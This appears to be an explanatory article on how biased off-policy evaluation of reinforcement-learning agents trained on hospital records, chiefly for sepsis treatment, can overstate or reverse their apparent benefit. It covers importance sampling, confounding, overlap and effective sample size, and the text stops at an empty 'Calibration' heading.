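# How biased off-policy evaluation leads to wrong conclusions about agents trained on retrospective data

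## Judging a policy from data another policy produced

Off-policy evaluation estimates how well a decision policy would perform, using only records made while a different policy was in use. It belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions and their long-run results, and it matters wherever a trial run of the new policy would be dangerous or expensive. For example, a program can learn a treatment policy from a hospital's past records, but nobody should try that policy on patients without some reason to expect it to do at least as well as current care. That reason usually comes from old records too.

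*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) presented what is probably the best-known agent of this kind, the AI Clinician. It recommends doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for intensive care patients with sepsis, in which a severe infection leads to life-threatening organ failure. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, a later study that used the system, describes how it works. The training data covered 17,083 patients from MIMIC-III, an open database of intensive care admissions in Boston. The developers cut each patient's record into four-hour blocks, and for each block the program assigns the patient to one of 750 states and outputs a dose of each treatment. They then scored the learned policy on further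 old records, from patients who had not been treated on the program's advice.

### States, actions and value

*Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) sets up the same problem with 19,275 sepsis patients from the same database, in a form simple enough to use for the definitions.

A *state* is the summary of the patient that the policy uses to choose an action, including vital signs, laboratory results and age. An *action* is one of 25 treatments, each combining one of five fluid levels with one of five vasopressor levels. A *reward* is a number that scores what follows an action. In the sepsis problem, it is zero at every step except the last, where it is +100 for survival and −100 for death. A *trajectory* is the full sequence of states, actions and rewards in one recorded case, and the *return* is its total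 reward. Analysts usually discount later rewards, multiplying them by a factor γ (a little below 1) for each step of delay.

A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The *behaviour policy*, written π_b, is the one that produced the recorded actions. In a hospital it is the sum of training, protocol and habit across many clinicians, and nobody has it written down as probabilities. The *target policy*, π_e, is the one whose performance is in question (the e stands for "evaluation policy", the other common name). Its *value* is the average return it would obtain if clinicians really used it. Voloshin, Le and colleagues (2019), in *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, define this as, in slightly simplified notation,

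$$V(\pi_e) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t r_t\right], \qquad a_t \sim \pi_e(\cdot \mid s_t)$$

where s_t, a_t and r_t are the state, action and reward at step t, and T is the number of steps. The expectation averages over which patients arrive, over any randomness in the policy, and over how patients respond. The condition on the right causes all the trouble. The formula calls for actions drawn from π_e, and the records hold actions drawn from π_b.

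Relating values on this scale to mortality rates makes them easier to interpret. With γ = 0.95 and stays that average 13 steps, Gottesman and colleagues approximate the value of a policy with mortality rate m as 0.95¹³ × (100(1 − m) − 100m). The 21% mortality in their cohort corresponds to a value of about 30. A policy that saved every patient would score about 51, and could score higher only by also shortening stays.

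### Why the average recorded outcome is the wrong number

That 30 is easy to estimate because the clinicians' policy generated the data. Averaging the recorded returns estimates that policy's value directly, and with thousands of patients the estimate is tight. The average doesn't estimate the target policy's value, because a different dose in one block changes the blood pressure in the next, which changes the state, the next dose, and eventually who survives. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2020) describes the target policy's value as counterfactual because it concerns outcomes under a policy that was not in force.

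A natural correction is to average outcomes only over patients whose treatment happened to agree with the target policy, but this can be worse than making no correction. In a hypothetical ward of 1,000 patients, clinicians decide only whether to give each patient a vasopressor. The drug doesn't affect deaths among mild cases, which are 5% either way, but it cuts deaths among severe cases from 60% to 40%. Clinicians give it to 10% of the mild cases and 90% of the severe ones.

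| | Treated | Deaths | Untreated | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild (800) | 80 | 4 | 720 | 36 |
| Severe (200) | 180 | 72 | 20 | 12 |
| All (1,000) | 260 | 76 | 740 | 48 |

Overall mortality under the behaviour policy is 12.4%. Suppose the target policy is to give nobody the drug. This would raise mortality to 16%, with 40 deaths among the mild cases and 120 among the severe. But the records contain 740 patients whose care matched the target policy exactly, and only 6.5% of them died, so withholding the drug seems to cut mortality almost in half. These patients did well because clinicians mostly left people untreated when they were not very ill.

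Two calculations recover the 16%. The first reweights the patients. Clinicians left 90% of mild cases and 10% of severe cases untreated, so each untreated mild patient counts as 1/0.9 patients and each untreated severe patient counts as ten. This gives 36/0.9 + 12/0.1 = 160 deaths among the 1,000 patients. The second imputes the missing outcomes by applying the death rates seen among untreated patients, 5% for mild cases and 60% for severe ones, to all 800 mild and 200 severe cases, which also gives 160 deaths. *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (2023) sorts estimation methods in general into reweighting and imputation.

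### Four conditions for a correct estimate

Both calculations worked because the ward satisfies four conditions. Real records can fail any of them.

*Overlap* requires that, in each state, clinicians sometimes took each action the target policy might take there. Namkoong and colleagues state it as π_b(a | h) > 0 whenever π_e(a | h) > 0, where h is the recorded history. Clinicians may also take actions the target policy never takes. Had the ward's clinicians treated all 200 severe patients, the records would contain nothing about severe patients without the drug, and no method could recover the 60% from them. A fitted model would still return a number, by extrapolation. *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* treats the gap as a limit on what the data can determine. It makes an assumption about how smoothly outcomes vary and gives a range for the policy's value instead of a single figure.

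Missing overlap is a practical problem in sepsis. Gottesman and colleagues found that their learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all such patients had received aggressive treatment, and many had died. The data included hardly any untreated cases to show that minimal treatment was worse.

There must also be *no unrecorded confounder*, which is a variable that influenced both the action and the outcome but is missing from the data. If the severity column were deleted from the ward's records, only the 6.5% would be left. In a sequential problem, the condition must hold at every step. Given the recorded history, the clinician's choice of action must carry no further information about how the patient would fare under any treatment. Statisticians call this sequential ignorability. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls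 it sequential exchangeability, and calls overlap "positivity". The survey also lists consistency, which means that the recorded reward is the one the same action would have brought if the target policy had chosen it.

Hospital data are unlikely to meet the condition that all confounders are recorded. Clinicians act on how a patient looks and what the patient tells them, and little of that is coded in the database. Namkoong and colleagues give the example of undiagnosed heart failure, which can delay the recognition of sepsis, and therefore antibiotics, and can also affect whether the patient survives. When such a factor is missing, the records don't determine the target policy's value, and neither importance weights nor an outcome model can correct the estimate. No statistical test on the records can establish that they include all the confounders, so people who know the disease have to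 make that judgement.

Researchers compress a patient's history into a *state* because the full history is unwieldy, but this can discard information that matters. If the state omits a severity score, the evaluation can't use it, even if the hospital recorded it. A better summary can't restore information that was missing from the history itself. Gottesman and colleagues tried compressing patients' current measurements by sorting them into 100 clusters. Rerunning the clustering from four other random starting points produced policies that agreed with the original on only 26% of treatment choices, and with 200 clusters agreement fell to 14%. Some of that disagreement may be between treatments of similar value, but it seems unlikely that every clustering kept the information needed for sound treatment decisions.

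The remaining condition is *correct action probabilities or a correct value model*, depending on the method. Suppose an analyst of the ward's records believed that clinicians left 20% of severe cases untreated, when the true figure is 10%. Each of the 20 untreated severe patients would then stand for five people, the estimated deaths would fall from 160 to 100, and withholding the drug would appear to result in lower mortality than the clinicians' policy (10% against 12.4%). An imputation model that put untreated severe mortality at 40% would also reverse the comparison, because it would estimate 12% mortality for withholding the drug. Neither error is large, and in a hospital the analyst has to estimate both the treatment probabilities and the mortality rates from the same records.

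### Bias, finite-sample bias and variance

*Bias*, used without qualification, means the error that remains however many records the analyst collects. With a million patients and no severity column, the ward's data would still give 6.5%. In *Generalizing Off-Policy Evaluation From a Causal Perspective For Sequential Decision-Making*, Parbhoo, Joshi and Doshi-Velez (2021) likewise separate uncertainty that more records would reduce from irreducible uncertainty. If the data do not identify a value, even infinite observational data would leave that irreducible uncertainty in place.

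*Finite-sample bias* is an average error that shrinks toward zero as the dataset grows. Weighted importance sampling, which averages returns using weights rescaled to sum to one, has this kind of bias. The bias can be worth accepting, since weighted importance sampling tended to be more accurate than the unbiased version in experiments by Voloshin and colleagues.

*Variance* is how much an estimate changes from one sample to the next. The reweighted estimate for the ward depends on 12 deaths among 20 people, each of whom counts tenfold, so one death more or fewer moves the estimated mortality by a percentage point. Chance alone would commonly shift the count by two, so a second ward with identical patients and clinicians might well produce an estimate of 14% or 18%.

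An estimate can have low variance and still be badly wrong. Gottesman and colleagues randomly split their sepsis data 50 times, each time learning a policy on one part and estimating its value on the other. Unweighted importance sampling gave estimates many orders of magnitude outside the possible range of ±100. Estimates from a fitted model of the patients clustered much more tightly, at around 50 to 70, but even a value of 50 implies that almost no patients die. Anyone who chose the method with the smaller spread would therefore get an implausible estimate.

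Confidence intervals and p-values mostly measure random variation, so they give no protection against bias. In *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, Rhee (2026) used data from 44,894 stroke patients and found an apparent improvement over physicians (p = 0.0002). The improvement shrank to a quarter of its size and lost statistical significance when Rhee removed baseline severity from the outcome score.

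The direction of an error matters as much as its size. When higher returns mean better outcomes, an estimate above the true value overstates a policy's benefit, and one below it understates the benefit. The reverse holds for mortality, so an estimate of 6.5% when the true rate is 16% overstates the benefit. Studies usually compare the target policy with the clinicians' own, whose value is easy to estimate from the records. Any overstatement of the target policy's value therefore adds directly to the claimed improvement.

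### How much rests on these estimates

In medicine, nearly all agents trained on past records are evaluated only on retrospective data. Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, reviewed 50 healthcare studies of such agents published between 2016 and 2026. Forty-five relied solely on retrospective evaluation. Two used a simulated environment, both for controlling blood glucose. Three ran a prospective trial in humans: one on glucose control in type 2 diabetes, one on deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease, and one on incontinence after prostate surgery. Two of these three are labelled a proof of concept or a pilot in their titles, and none concerned sepsis.

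So nine in ten studies had no prospective measurement, not even a simulated one, to compare with the estimate. If the estimate had the wrong sign, nothing in the study's design would have revealed it. Frost and colleagues worry that such false optimism could justify a clinical trial of a poor policy. In their own simulated insulin trial, retrospective evaluation predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times better than some agents achieved. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2019), in *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare*, argue that retrospective estimates are most reliable for policies close to what clinicians already do, because more of the recorded cases are relevant. The estimates are therefore better suited to refining existing practice than to showing that an agent found a strikingly different and better treatment, where they have the least data to support them.

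Off-policy evaluation methods fall into a few families. Importance sampling weights each recorded return by how likely the trajectory's actions are under the target policy relative to the behaviour policy. Model-based methods learn from the records how patients respond to treatment, then simulate the target policy in the learned model. Fitted Q evaluation fits a separate value function for a fixed target policy by repeated regression on the records. A direct Q estimate instead takes the policy's value from the value function learned while training it. Doubly robust estimators start with a fitted value model and correct its estimates with importance weights.

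Voloshin and colleagues compared 33 methods, mostly from these families, in eight simulated environments and found that none was consistently the most accurate. Accuracy depended on the length of the trajectories, the distance between the two policies, the quality of the fitted model and many other factors. They could measure accuracy because they could run each target policy 10,000 times in simulation and treat the average return as its true value, a figure that hospital records don't provide.

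## Reweighting recorded cases: importance sampling

Counting each untreated severe patient in the hypothetical ward ten times was importance sampling with a single decision, and it recovered the right mortality for a policy of never treating. *Eligibility Traces for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (Precup, Sutton and Singh, 2000) adapted the technique to sequences of decisions. Importance sampling uses the recorded outcomes and the probability of each recorded action under both the policy that generated the records and the policy being evaluated. It doesn't require a model of how patients respond to treatment.

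### The ordinary estimator

Suppose a case x turns up in the records with probability q(x) and would turn up under the target policy with probability p(x). For any outcome f(x),

$$\mathbb{E}_p[f(x)] = \sum_x p(x)\,f(x) = \sum_x q(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,f(x) = \mathbb{E}_q\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,f(x)\right]$$

The middle step multiplies and divides by q(x), which works as long as q(x) is above zero wherever p(x) is. So an analyst can get the average outcome under the target policy by multiplying each recorded outcome by p(x)/q(x) and averaging the results.

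In a sequential problem, x is a whole trajectory. Its probability is a long product: the chance of the starting state and then, at every step, the chance of the action and the chance of the reward and next state that followed. Nobody knows the chances that describe the patient's response. But they are the same whichever policy picked the action, so they cancel from the ratio and leave only the action probabilities. The importance weight of trajectory i is therefore

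$$w_i = \prod_{t=0}^{T_i-1} \frac{\pi_e(a_{i,t} \mid s_{i,t})}{\pi_b(a_{i,t} \mid s_{i,t})}$$

and ordinary importance sampling estimates the target policy's value from n trajectories with returns G_i as

$$\hat{V}_{IS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,G_i$$

Many learned policies are deterministic, meaning they recommend exactly one action in each state. For these, the numerator at each step is 1 if the clinician did what the policy recommends and 0 otherwise, so a single mismatch gives the whole trajectory a weight of 0. A trajectory that matches at every step gets a weight of 1 divided by the probability that clinicians would have acted that way.

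This estimator is unbiased for any number of trajectories, provided that overlap holds, the probabilities in the denominator are true, and the state includes every confounder. Precup and colleagues made a stronger assumption than overlap, namely that the behaviour policy gives every action some probability in every state. In a hospital, the denominators are estimates, and errors in them multiply along the trajectory.

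An unbiased estimator can still give estimates that are usually far from the truth. *Importance Sampling for Fair Policy Selection* (Doroudi, Thomas and Brunskill, 2017, abridged in 2018) gives an example with one decision. The behaviour policy chooses an action worth 0.1 nine times in ten and an action worth 1 otherwise. The target policy always chooses the better action, so its value is 1. With a single record, the estimate is 0 nine times in ten and 10 otherwise. These estimates average 1, but neither is close to 1, and nine times in ten the target policy looks worse than the behaviour policy.

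### Weighting each reward separately

A reward can't depend on actions that come after it. Precup and colleagues used this to define per-decision importance sampling, which multiplies each reward only by the ratios up to that point:

$$\hat{V}_{PD} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t=0}^{T_i-1} \gamma^t\, r_{i,t}\, \left(\rho_{i,0}\,\rho_{i,1}\cdots\rho_{i,t}\right)$$

Here ρ with subscripts i and t is the target policy's probability of the action recorded at step t of trajectory i, divided by the behaviour policy's probability of that action.

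Precup and colleagues proved that this version is also unbiased under their conditions. *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (2019) describes it as an attempt to reduce the large variance that rare events cause in the ordinary estimator. It can help a lot when rewards arrive throughout the trajectory, as they might in diabetes if each hour with blood glucose in range earned a reward. But if the only reward is for survival or death at the end, as in many sepsis studies, that reward is multiplied by every ratio in the trajectory, and the estimate is the same as with ordinary importance sampling.

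### Weighted importance sampling

The more popular version in medicine divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of trajectories:

$$\hat{V}_{WIS} = \frac{w_1 G_1 + w_2 G_2 + \cdots + w_n G_n}{w_1 + w_2 + \cdots + w_n}$$

Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights, so a very large weight on an unlikely trajectory appears in both the numerator and the denominator, which reduces how much it can shift the estimate. The estimate is a weighted average of the recorded returns, so it can't fall outside their range.

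Under overlap the expected weight is exactly 1, because

$$\mathbb{E}_b[w] = \sum_x q(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)} = \sum_x p(x) = 1$$

With enough data, then, the sum of the weights approaches n and the weighted and ordinary estimates converge on the same value. Before that point the weighted estimate is biased, and the extreme case shows in which direction. With one trajectory,

$$\hat{V}_{WIS} = \frac{w_1 G_1}{w_1} = G_1$$

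The estimate no longer depends on the target policy. If the one recorded patient survived, the estimate is survival for any policy that gives the recorded actions some probability, whether that policy is random or much like the clinicians'. Averaged over the patients the analyst might draw, the estimate equals the value of the clinicians' policy.

For a deterministic policy, the estimate is the patient's outcome if their care matched the policy, and otherwise it is undefined (zero divided by zero). In the ward, the estimated mortality for never treating therefore averages 6.5%, the same misleading figure as in the naive comparison, when the truth is 16%. As records accumulate, the weighted estimate moves from 6.5% to 16%. How far it has moved in a given study depends on how many patients have substantial weight, which can be very few even in a large database.

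A sound way to rescale the per-decision version is to take a weighted average of the rewards at each step separately and then add up these averages. Precup and colleagues instead pooled every step of every trajectory into one numerator and one denominator. The result does not converge to the true value as data accumulate, although they described it as consistent. Suppose the two policies are identical and there is no discount, so that every ratio is 1. The numerator is then the total of all rewards and the denominator is the total number of steps, so the formula returns the average reward per step. For 13-step trajectories, that is a thirteenth of the value, however many patients there are.

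*EHR-MPC* (2026), which describes a system that plans sepsis treatment with simulated patients, still uses the pooled form to score changes in SOFA, a standard measure of organ failure. Reward per step may rank policies sensibly if patients would stay in intensive care equally long under each, but treatment affects length of stay.

### Long stays use up the data

Suppose that clinicians take the action a deterministic policy recommends 70% of the time, independently at each step, which is quite close agreement for a choice among 25 treatments. Of the patients who stay three steps, 0.7³ or 34% are treated as the policy recommends at every step, and each has a weight of about 3. Of those who stay 13 steps, 0.7¹³ or 0.97% match at every step. In a test set of 3,855 such patients, that is about 37 people, each with a weight of 103. If stays were twice as long, the expected number of matches would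 be 0.4, so most datasets of that size would contain no matching patients.

The variance of the weights in this example is 1/0.7ᵀ − 1 for a stay of T steps, so it grows exponentially with the horizon. It also falls sharply as agreement rises. At 90% agreement, a quarter of the 13-step patients would match, or about 980 of the 3,855.

The correct weights compensate for the loss of long stays, but only on average. If 1,000 patients stay three steps and 1,000 stay 13, and treatment has no effect on length of stay, about 343 of the first group match, each with a weight of 2.9, and about ten of the second, each with a weight of 103. Each group's weights add up to roughly 1,000, but all the information in the estimate about long-stay patients comes from about ten people.

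Analysts often respond by capping the largest weights. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) describes a retrospective evaluation with weighted importance sampling that trimmed the weights lightly, cutting the top 0.1% to the 99.9th percentile. Capping all weights at 10 would have a drastic effect in the mixed group above, because the ten long-stay patients would then carry 9% of the total weight instead of half. If 10% of short-stay and 30% of long-stay patients die under the target policy, its true mortality is 20%, but the capped estimate would be about 12%. A cap reduces variance by giving less weight to the trajectories that are most underrepresented in the records, so it can make the policy look better or worse than it is, depending on how those patients fare.

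The effect of a cap also depends on whether it applies to each step's ratio or to their product. The formula in *EHR-MPC* limits the ratio at each step to 10, so the product over 13 steps could in principle still reach 10¹³.

### Effective sample size

An estimate from a cohort of thousands can thus depend on just a few dozen people. Researchers usually measure this with the effective sample size, but they use that term for two different quantities.

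One definition of effective sample size is the number of trajectories with non-zero weight. Gottesman and colleagues use it in their guidelines, where it means the number of patients whose care agreed with the proposed policy. It is easy to explain to a clinician, but it only makes sense for deterministic policies, because a policy that gives every action some probability gives every patient a non-zero weight.

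The other version takes account of how unequal the weights are:

$$ESS = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

If m patients share the same weight and the rest have none, this formula also gives m. If the non-zero weights differ, it gives less than the number of patients who have them. Of the 2,000 patients with mixed stays, 353 have non-zero weight, but the formula gives 38 because ten of them carry half the total weight. Readers therefore need to check which definition of "effective sample size" a paper uses.

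Some recent effective sample sizes, by the weight-based definition, are very low. Rhee's was 93.6 for 44,894 stroke patients, or 0.21% of the cohort, and the largest weight was 9.8 × 10¹⁴. Rhee cites 10% as a common threshold for a reliable estimate. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) reports an effective sample size of 2.46 from 500 test patients, for a policy fitted to the clinicians' own actions. If that policy had agreed exactly with the separate model of clinician behaviour in the denominator of the weights, every weight would have been 1 and the effective sample size would have been 500. Presumably the two disagreed a little at each step, and the disagreements multiplied over stays that averaged nearly ten steps.

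One way to raise the effective sample size is to evaluate a policy that sometimes departs from the agent's recommendations. Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, replaced each deterministic recommendation with a mixture, in which the policy takes the recommended action with probability 0.9 and otherwise chooses as the clinicians would. A mismatch then multiplies a patient's weight by 0.1 instead of reducing it to zero. In the example with 70% agreement and 13 steps, this would raise the effective sample size from 37 to about 80. However, the estimate then applies to the mixture, not to the agent acting alone. In the same example, a patient treated under the mixture would get the recommended treatment at all 13 steps only 67% of the time.

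Gottesman and colleagues also suggest evaluating policies that can recommend more than one action. They argue that this makes clinical sense because a doctor could be shown several reasonable options and choose among them. Hospitals might then use the softer policy itself, which would remove the objection.

As *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2015) explains, the weight-based formula only roughly approximates how much precision an analyst loses by sampling from the wrong distribution, and it leaves out the outcome. The same weights therefore give the same effective sample size whether the analyst is studying mortality or length of stay. The formula also becomes unreliable when the weights have a very heavy tail. In *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018) went through the derivation and concluded that it depends on so many assumptions that the formula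 is hard to regard as even a reasonable approximation. A value as low as 2.46 is still strong evidence against an estimate, but a large value is much weaker evidence that the estimate is sound, because the formula uses only the weights of patients in the sample.

### When the missing patients are the ones who would die

A second hypothetical hospital shows how serious this problem can be. Half of its patients have mild cases, and 5% of them die with or without a certain drug. The other half have severe cases, and 40% of them die with the drug and 80% without it. Clinicians treat half of the mild cases and all of the severe ones, so observed mortality is 22.5%. Treating no one would raise it to 42.5%.

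To evaluate a policy of never treating patients, the analyst gives each untreated mild patient a weight of 2, since clinicians left half of the mild cases untreated. Treated patients get a weight of zero, which removes every severe case. The weighted estimate is therefore the 5% mortality of the patients who remain. The policy appears to cut deaths by more than three-quarters, although it would nearly double them. A larger dataset would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

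Effective sample size does not reveal the problem here. In a cohort of 1,000 patients, 250 have a weight of 2 and the rest have a weight of 0, so both definitions give an effective sample size of 250. This is 25% of the cohort, well above the 10% threshold.

The lack of overlap is visible in the mean weight, which is 0.5 but would be 1 on average with overlap. The shortfall is the share of the target policy's patients that the records can't contain. Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights, which scales the remaining half up to represent everyone, so the shortfall no longer shows in the result.

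Ordinary importance sampling doesn't rescale, but its answer isn't right either. It in effect gives the missing half a return of zero, so the error depends on what zero happens to mean:

| Scoring | Clinicians' value | True value of never treating | Ordinary estimate | Weighted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death 1, survival 0 | 0.225 | 0.425 | 0.025 | 0.05 |
| Survival 1, death 0 | 0.775 | 0.575 | 0.475 | 0.95 |
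| Survival +100, death −100 | 55 | 15 | 45 | 90 |

The ordinary estimate is too pessimistic when scored by survival and far too optimistic when scored by deaths. In general, if returns measure something good and are never negative, missing overlap can't raise the ordinary estimate above the true value on average. The weighted estimate corresponds to 5% mortality in every row.

*Importance Sampling with Unequal Support* (Thomas and Brunskill, 2017) develops a variant of importance sampling for cases where the recorded and target distributions don't cover the same outcomes, and applies it to diabetes treatment. The paper identifies settings where ordinary importance sampling is biased and the variant isn't, and others where the reverse is true. In the hospital above, though, no choice of weights could reveal the 80%.

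### What happened with real sepsis patients

Gottesman and colleagues gave an early demonstration of these problems on hospital data. Across 50 random splits of the sepsis cohort, an average of only 25 of the 3,855 test patients had a non-zero weight under the learned deterministic policy. These patients also had shorter stays, averaging 3.7 four-hour steps against 13 for the whole cohort.

Even if all 25 patients had counted equally, the standard error would have been about 8 percentage points, assuming mortality near the cohort's 21%. A policy that cut deaths by a third would therefore have been hard to tell from one that had no effect on mortality.

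Some loss of data is unavoidable when a policy recommends one fixed action in each state and clinicians vary in what they do, even if the policy stays close to clinical practice. Gottesman and colleagues tested the deterministic policy closest to what clinicians did, which takes their most common action in every state. Only 167 test patients received the recommended action at every step, and their stays averaged six steps.

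Gottesman and colleagues then compared four policies: the learned one, the clinicians' own, one that chose treatments at random, and one that never gave fluids or vasopressors. Under a weighted per-decision estimator, never treating appeared to do best. The estimates were noisy, and they drew no firm ranking from them, but they could explain this result. The estimate for never treating included only patients who had received neither treatment at any point, and clinicians leave patients untreated when they are at low risk. A different estimator, which adds a fitted model to the weights, favoured the learned policy, but the model's optimistic bias carried over into its estimate.

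Unweighted importance sampling gave impossible values on the same data, and Gottesman and colleagues treat this as a reason to distrust the weighted estimates too. This check is useful because the weighted formula always gives a believable number, even when that number is based on little data.

A policy can benefit from this error even if its choices are absurd for only some patients. Nanayakkara, Clermont and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying cardiovascular modelling with deep reinforcement learning for uncertainty aware control*, point out that an agent could score very well by withholding treatment from critical patients. Clinicians almost never do that, except when a family decides to stop extraordinary measures, so the trajectories of critical patients would get weights near zero and most of the deaths in the data would drop out of the estimate. They argue that this would happen even if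 the clinicians' true action probabilities were known. They put their own off-policy estimates in a supplement and did not claim that their policy would improve outcomes.

Learning algorithms can drift towards such policies, as those of Gottesman and colleagues did. The lack of untreated severe cases can therefore distort the evaluation in the same direction as it distorted the learning.

### Which policies look better than they are

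Researchers mostly use these estimates to compare policies, and a comparison can be wrong even when overlap holds and the action probabilities are exact. Doroudi and colleagues call a selection method unfair if it picks the worse of two policies more often than the better one. They built two simulated problems in which importance sampling is unfair in this sense. In both, the recorded actions came from a policy that chose between two actions at random.

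The first problem is a chain of ten states. Moving right earns nothing until the end of the chain, where each further move right earns 10. Moving left earns 1 immediately and returns the agent to the start. One target policy moves right 99% of the time and the other moves left 99% of the time. The right-moving policy earns far more over 200 steps. Both policies are equally far from the random behaviour policy, and their importance weights have the same distribution. With 1,000 recorded trajectories, ordinary importance sampling ranked the left-moving policy higher around 60% of the time, and weighted importance sampling around 95% of the time. The random policy seldom reaches the end of the chain and stays there, so the records contain few examples of the large reward.

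Doroudi and colleagues note that a person could see from a brief look at the same data that going right leads to reward. Importance sampling can't use that pattern because it treats each trajectory as a whole and assumes nothing about how the states connect.

The second problem concerns the length of trajectories. Each case lasts either 2 steps or 80, with equal probability. Policy X nearly always takes the action that pays in short cases, and policy Y nearly always takes the one that pays in long cases. When run in the simulation, Y earned 39.52 and X earned 1.39. The median estimates reversed the order:

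| | Return when run | Ordinary estimate | Weighted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy X | 1.39 | 0.98 | 1.98 |
| Policy Y | 39.52 | 0.010 | 0.020 |

The estimates describe only the short cases, where X really is better, because the long cases in the data get almost no weight. Each action that agrees with a policy's preference multiplies a case's weight by 0.99/0.5 = 1.98, and each that disagrees multiplies it by 0.02. A random 80-step case has about 40 of each, so its weight is around 10⁻⁵⁶. A long case that agrees almost everywhere would have an enormous weight, but such cases are too rare to appear in a dataset of realistic size.

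As a partial remedy, Doroudi and colleagues proposed per-horizon weighted importance sampling, which computes a weighted estimate for each trajectory length and then combines the estimates according to how common each length is. In the two-length problem, this restored the right choice. But the simple version assumes that the policy doesn't affect how long cases last. In intensive care it does, because a stay can end in recovery or death. For such problems, Doroudi and colleagues offer only a heuristic for setting the proportions. Sun and Tang use a per-horizon estimator for sepsis and cap the weights, loosening the cap as stays get longer.

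These errors can also work against the new agent. In the one-decision example, the better new policy usually scored lower than the old one, and in the chain, the short-sighted policy looked better than it was. In a hospital, the effect of favouring short stays depends on whether most patients with short stays went home or died.

Doroudi and colleagues also derived a condition that guarantees ordinary importance sampling will pick the better of two policies at least half the time. The largest possible weights must be small relative to the square root of the number of trajectories. Suppose two policies like the one in the 13-step example with 70% agreement each have a largest weight of 103, and their survival rates differ by five percentage points. Meeting the condition would then take about 5.9 million patients. The bound is loose, and far fewer patients might be enough in practice. Doroudi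 and colleagues expect that a procedure that required the condition to hold would often select neither policy.

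## Estimating how the recorded actions were chosen

The analyst of the hypothetical ward knew that clinicians left 10% of severe cases untreated. Real hospitals don't log the probability with which a clinician chose a dose, so analysts have to estimate the denominator of every importance weight with a model. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* points out that this denominator is the same quantity as the propensity score in causal inference.

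Tang and Wiens (2021), in *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, describe the two usual ways to estimate how clinicians chose the recorded actions. With a limited number of discrete states, the analyst counts how often clinicians took each action in each state. With continuous measurements, the analyst trains a classifier to predict the clinician's action and uses its predicted probabilities. The classifier varies a lot between sepsis studies. *EHR-MPC* uses logistic regression over four classes of action, Sun and Tang base their estimate on the most similar recorded patients, and *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* uses a neural network.

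### How small errors multiply

Suppose the model underestimates the probability of every recorded action by 10%, for example estimating 0.63 when the true probability is 0.70. Each step's ratio is then too large by a factor of 1/0.9, and a 13-step weight is too large by a factor of 1/0.9¹³, or about 3.9. If the model instead overestimates every probability by 10%, the weight is only 29% of its correct value.

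*Representation Balancing MDPs for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2018) turns this into a bound. If rewards are never negative, the relative error in each probability is at most δ, and the analyst fits the behaviour model on separate data, then the bias of ordinary importance sampling over H steps is at most

$$\left[(1-\delta)^{-H} - 1\right] V(\pi_e)$$

The paper also gives an example that reaches the bound. An agent chooses between two actions H times, and only one sequence of choices earns a reward, which is 1. The target policy always follows that sequence, so its value is 1. The behaviour policy picks at random, but the fitted model puts the probability of each rewarded choice at 0.45 instead of 0.5. With H = 13, the estimate averages 3.9, although no policy can earn more than 1.

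This is a worst case, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel along a trajectory. It is hard to say how much they cancel in hospital data. A patient's age, diagnosis and severity change slowly, so a model that misjudges how clinicians treat that patient at one step will probably misjudge it at the next step too.

### What rescaling the weights can cancel

Because weighted importance sampling rescales the weights, an error that multiplies all of them by the same factor has no effect. If all stays last 13 steps and all weights are 3.9 times too large, the estimate is still right. But stays differ in length, and the same 10% error per step distorts long stays more than short ones. Take again the mixed group of 1,000 patients who stay three steps and 1,000 who stay 13, with mortality of 10% and 30% under the target policy:

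| Error in every fitted probability | Short-stay weights multiplied by | Long-stay weights multiplied by | Weighted estimate of mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 20% |
| 10% too low | 1.37 | 3.93 | 25% |
| 10% too high | 0.75 | 0.29 | 16% |

The per-horizon estimator would remove this error because it rescales within each length of stay, but it can't remove an error that depends on how sick the patient is. Suppose every stay lasts 13 steps, half the patients are severe, and mortality under the target policy is 5% for mild cases and 40% for severe ones, or 22.5% overall. If the model's probabilities for the recorded actions are exactly right for mild patients but 10% too high at each step for severe ones, the severe patients keep only 29% of their proper weight and the estimate falls to 13%.

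An error in that direction is quite plausible because most classifiers smooth over similar patients, which tends to raise the estimated probability of rare actions. If clinicians rarely withhold treatment from the sickest patients but often withhold it from slightly healthier ones, a smoothed model will overstate how often the sickest go untreated. The few who did go untreated then get too little weight, and a policy of withholding treatment looks safer than it is. The ward analyst made a one-step version of this error by putting the untreated share of severe cases at 20% instead of 10%. Even with rescaled weights, the estimated mortality is 11% instead of 16%.

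### Calibration

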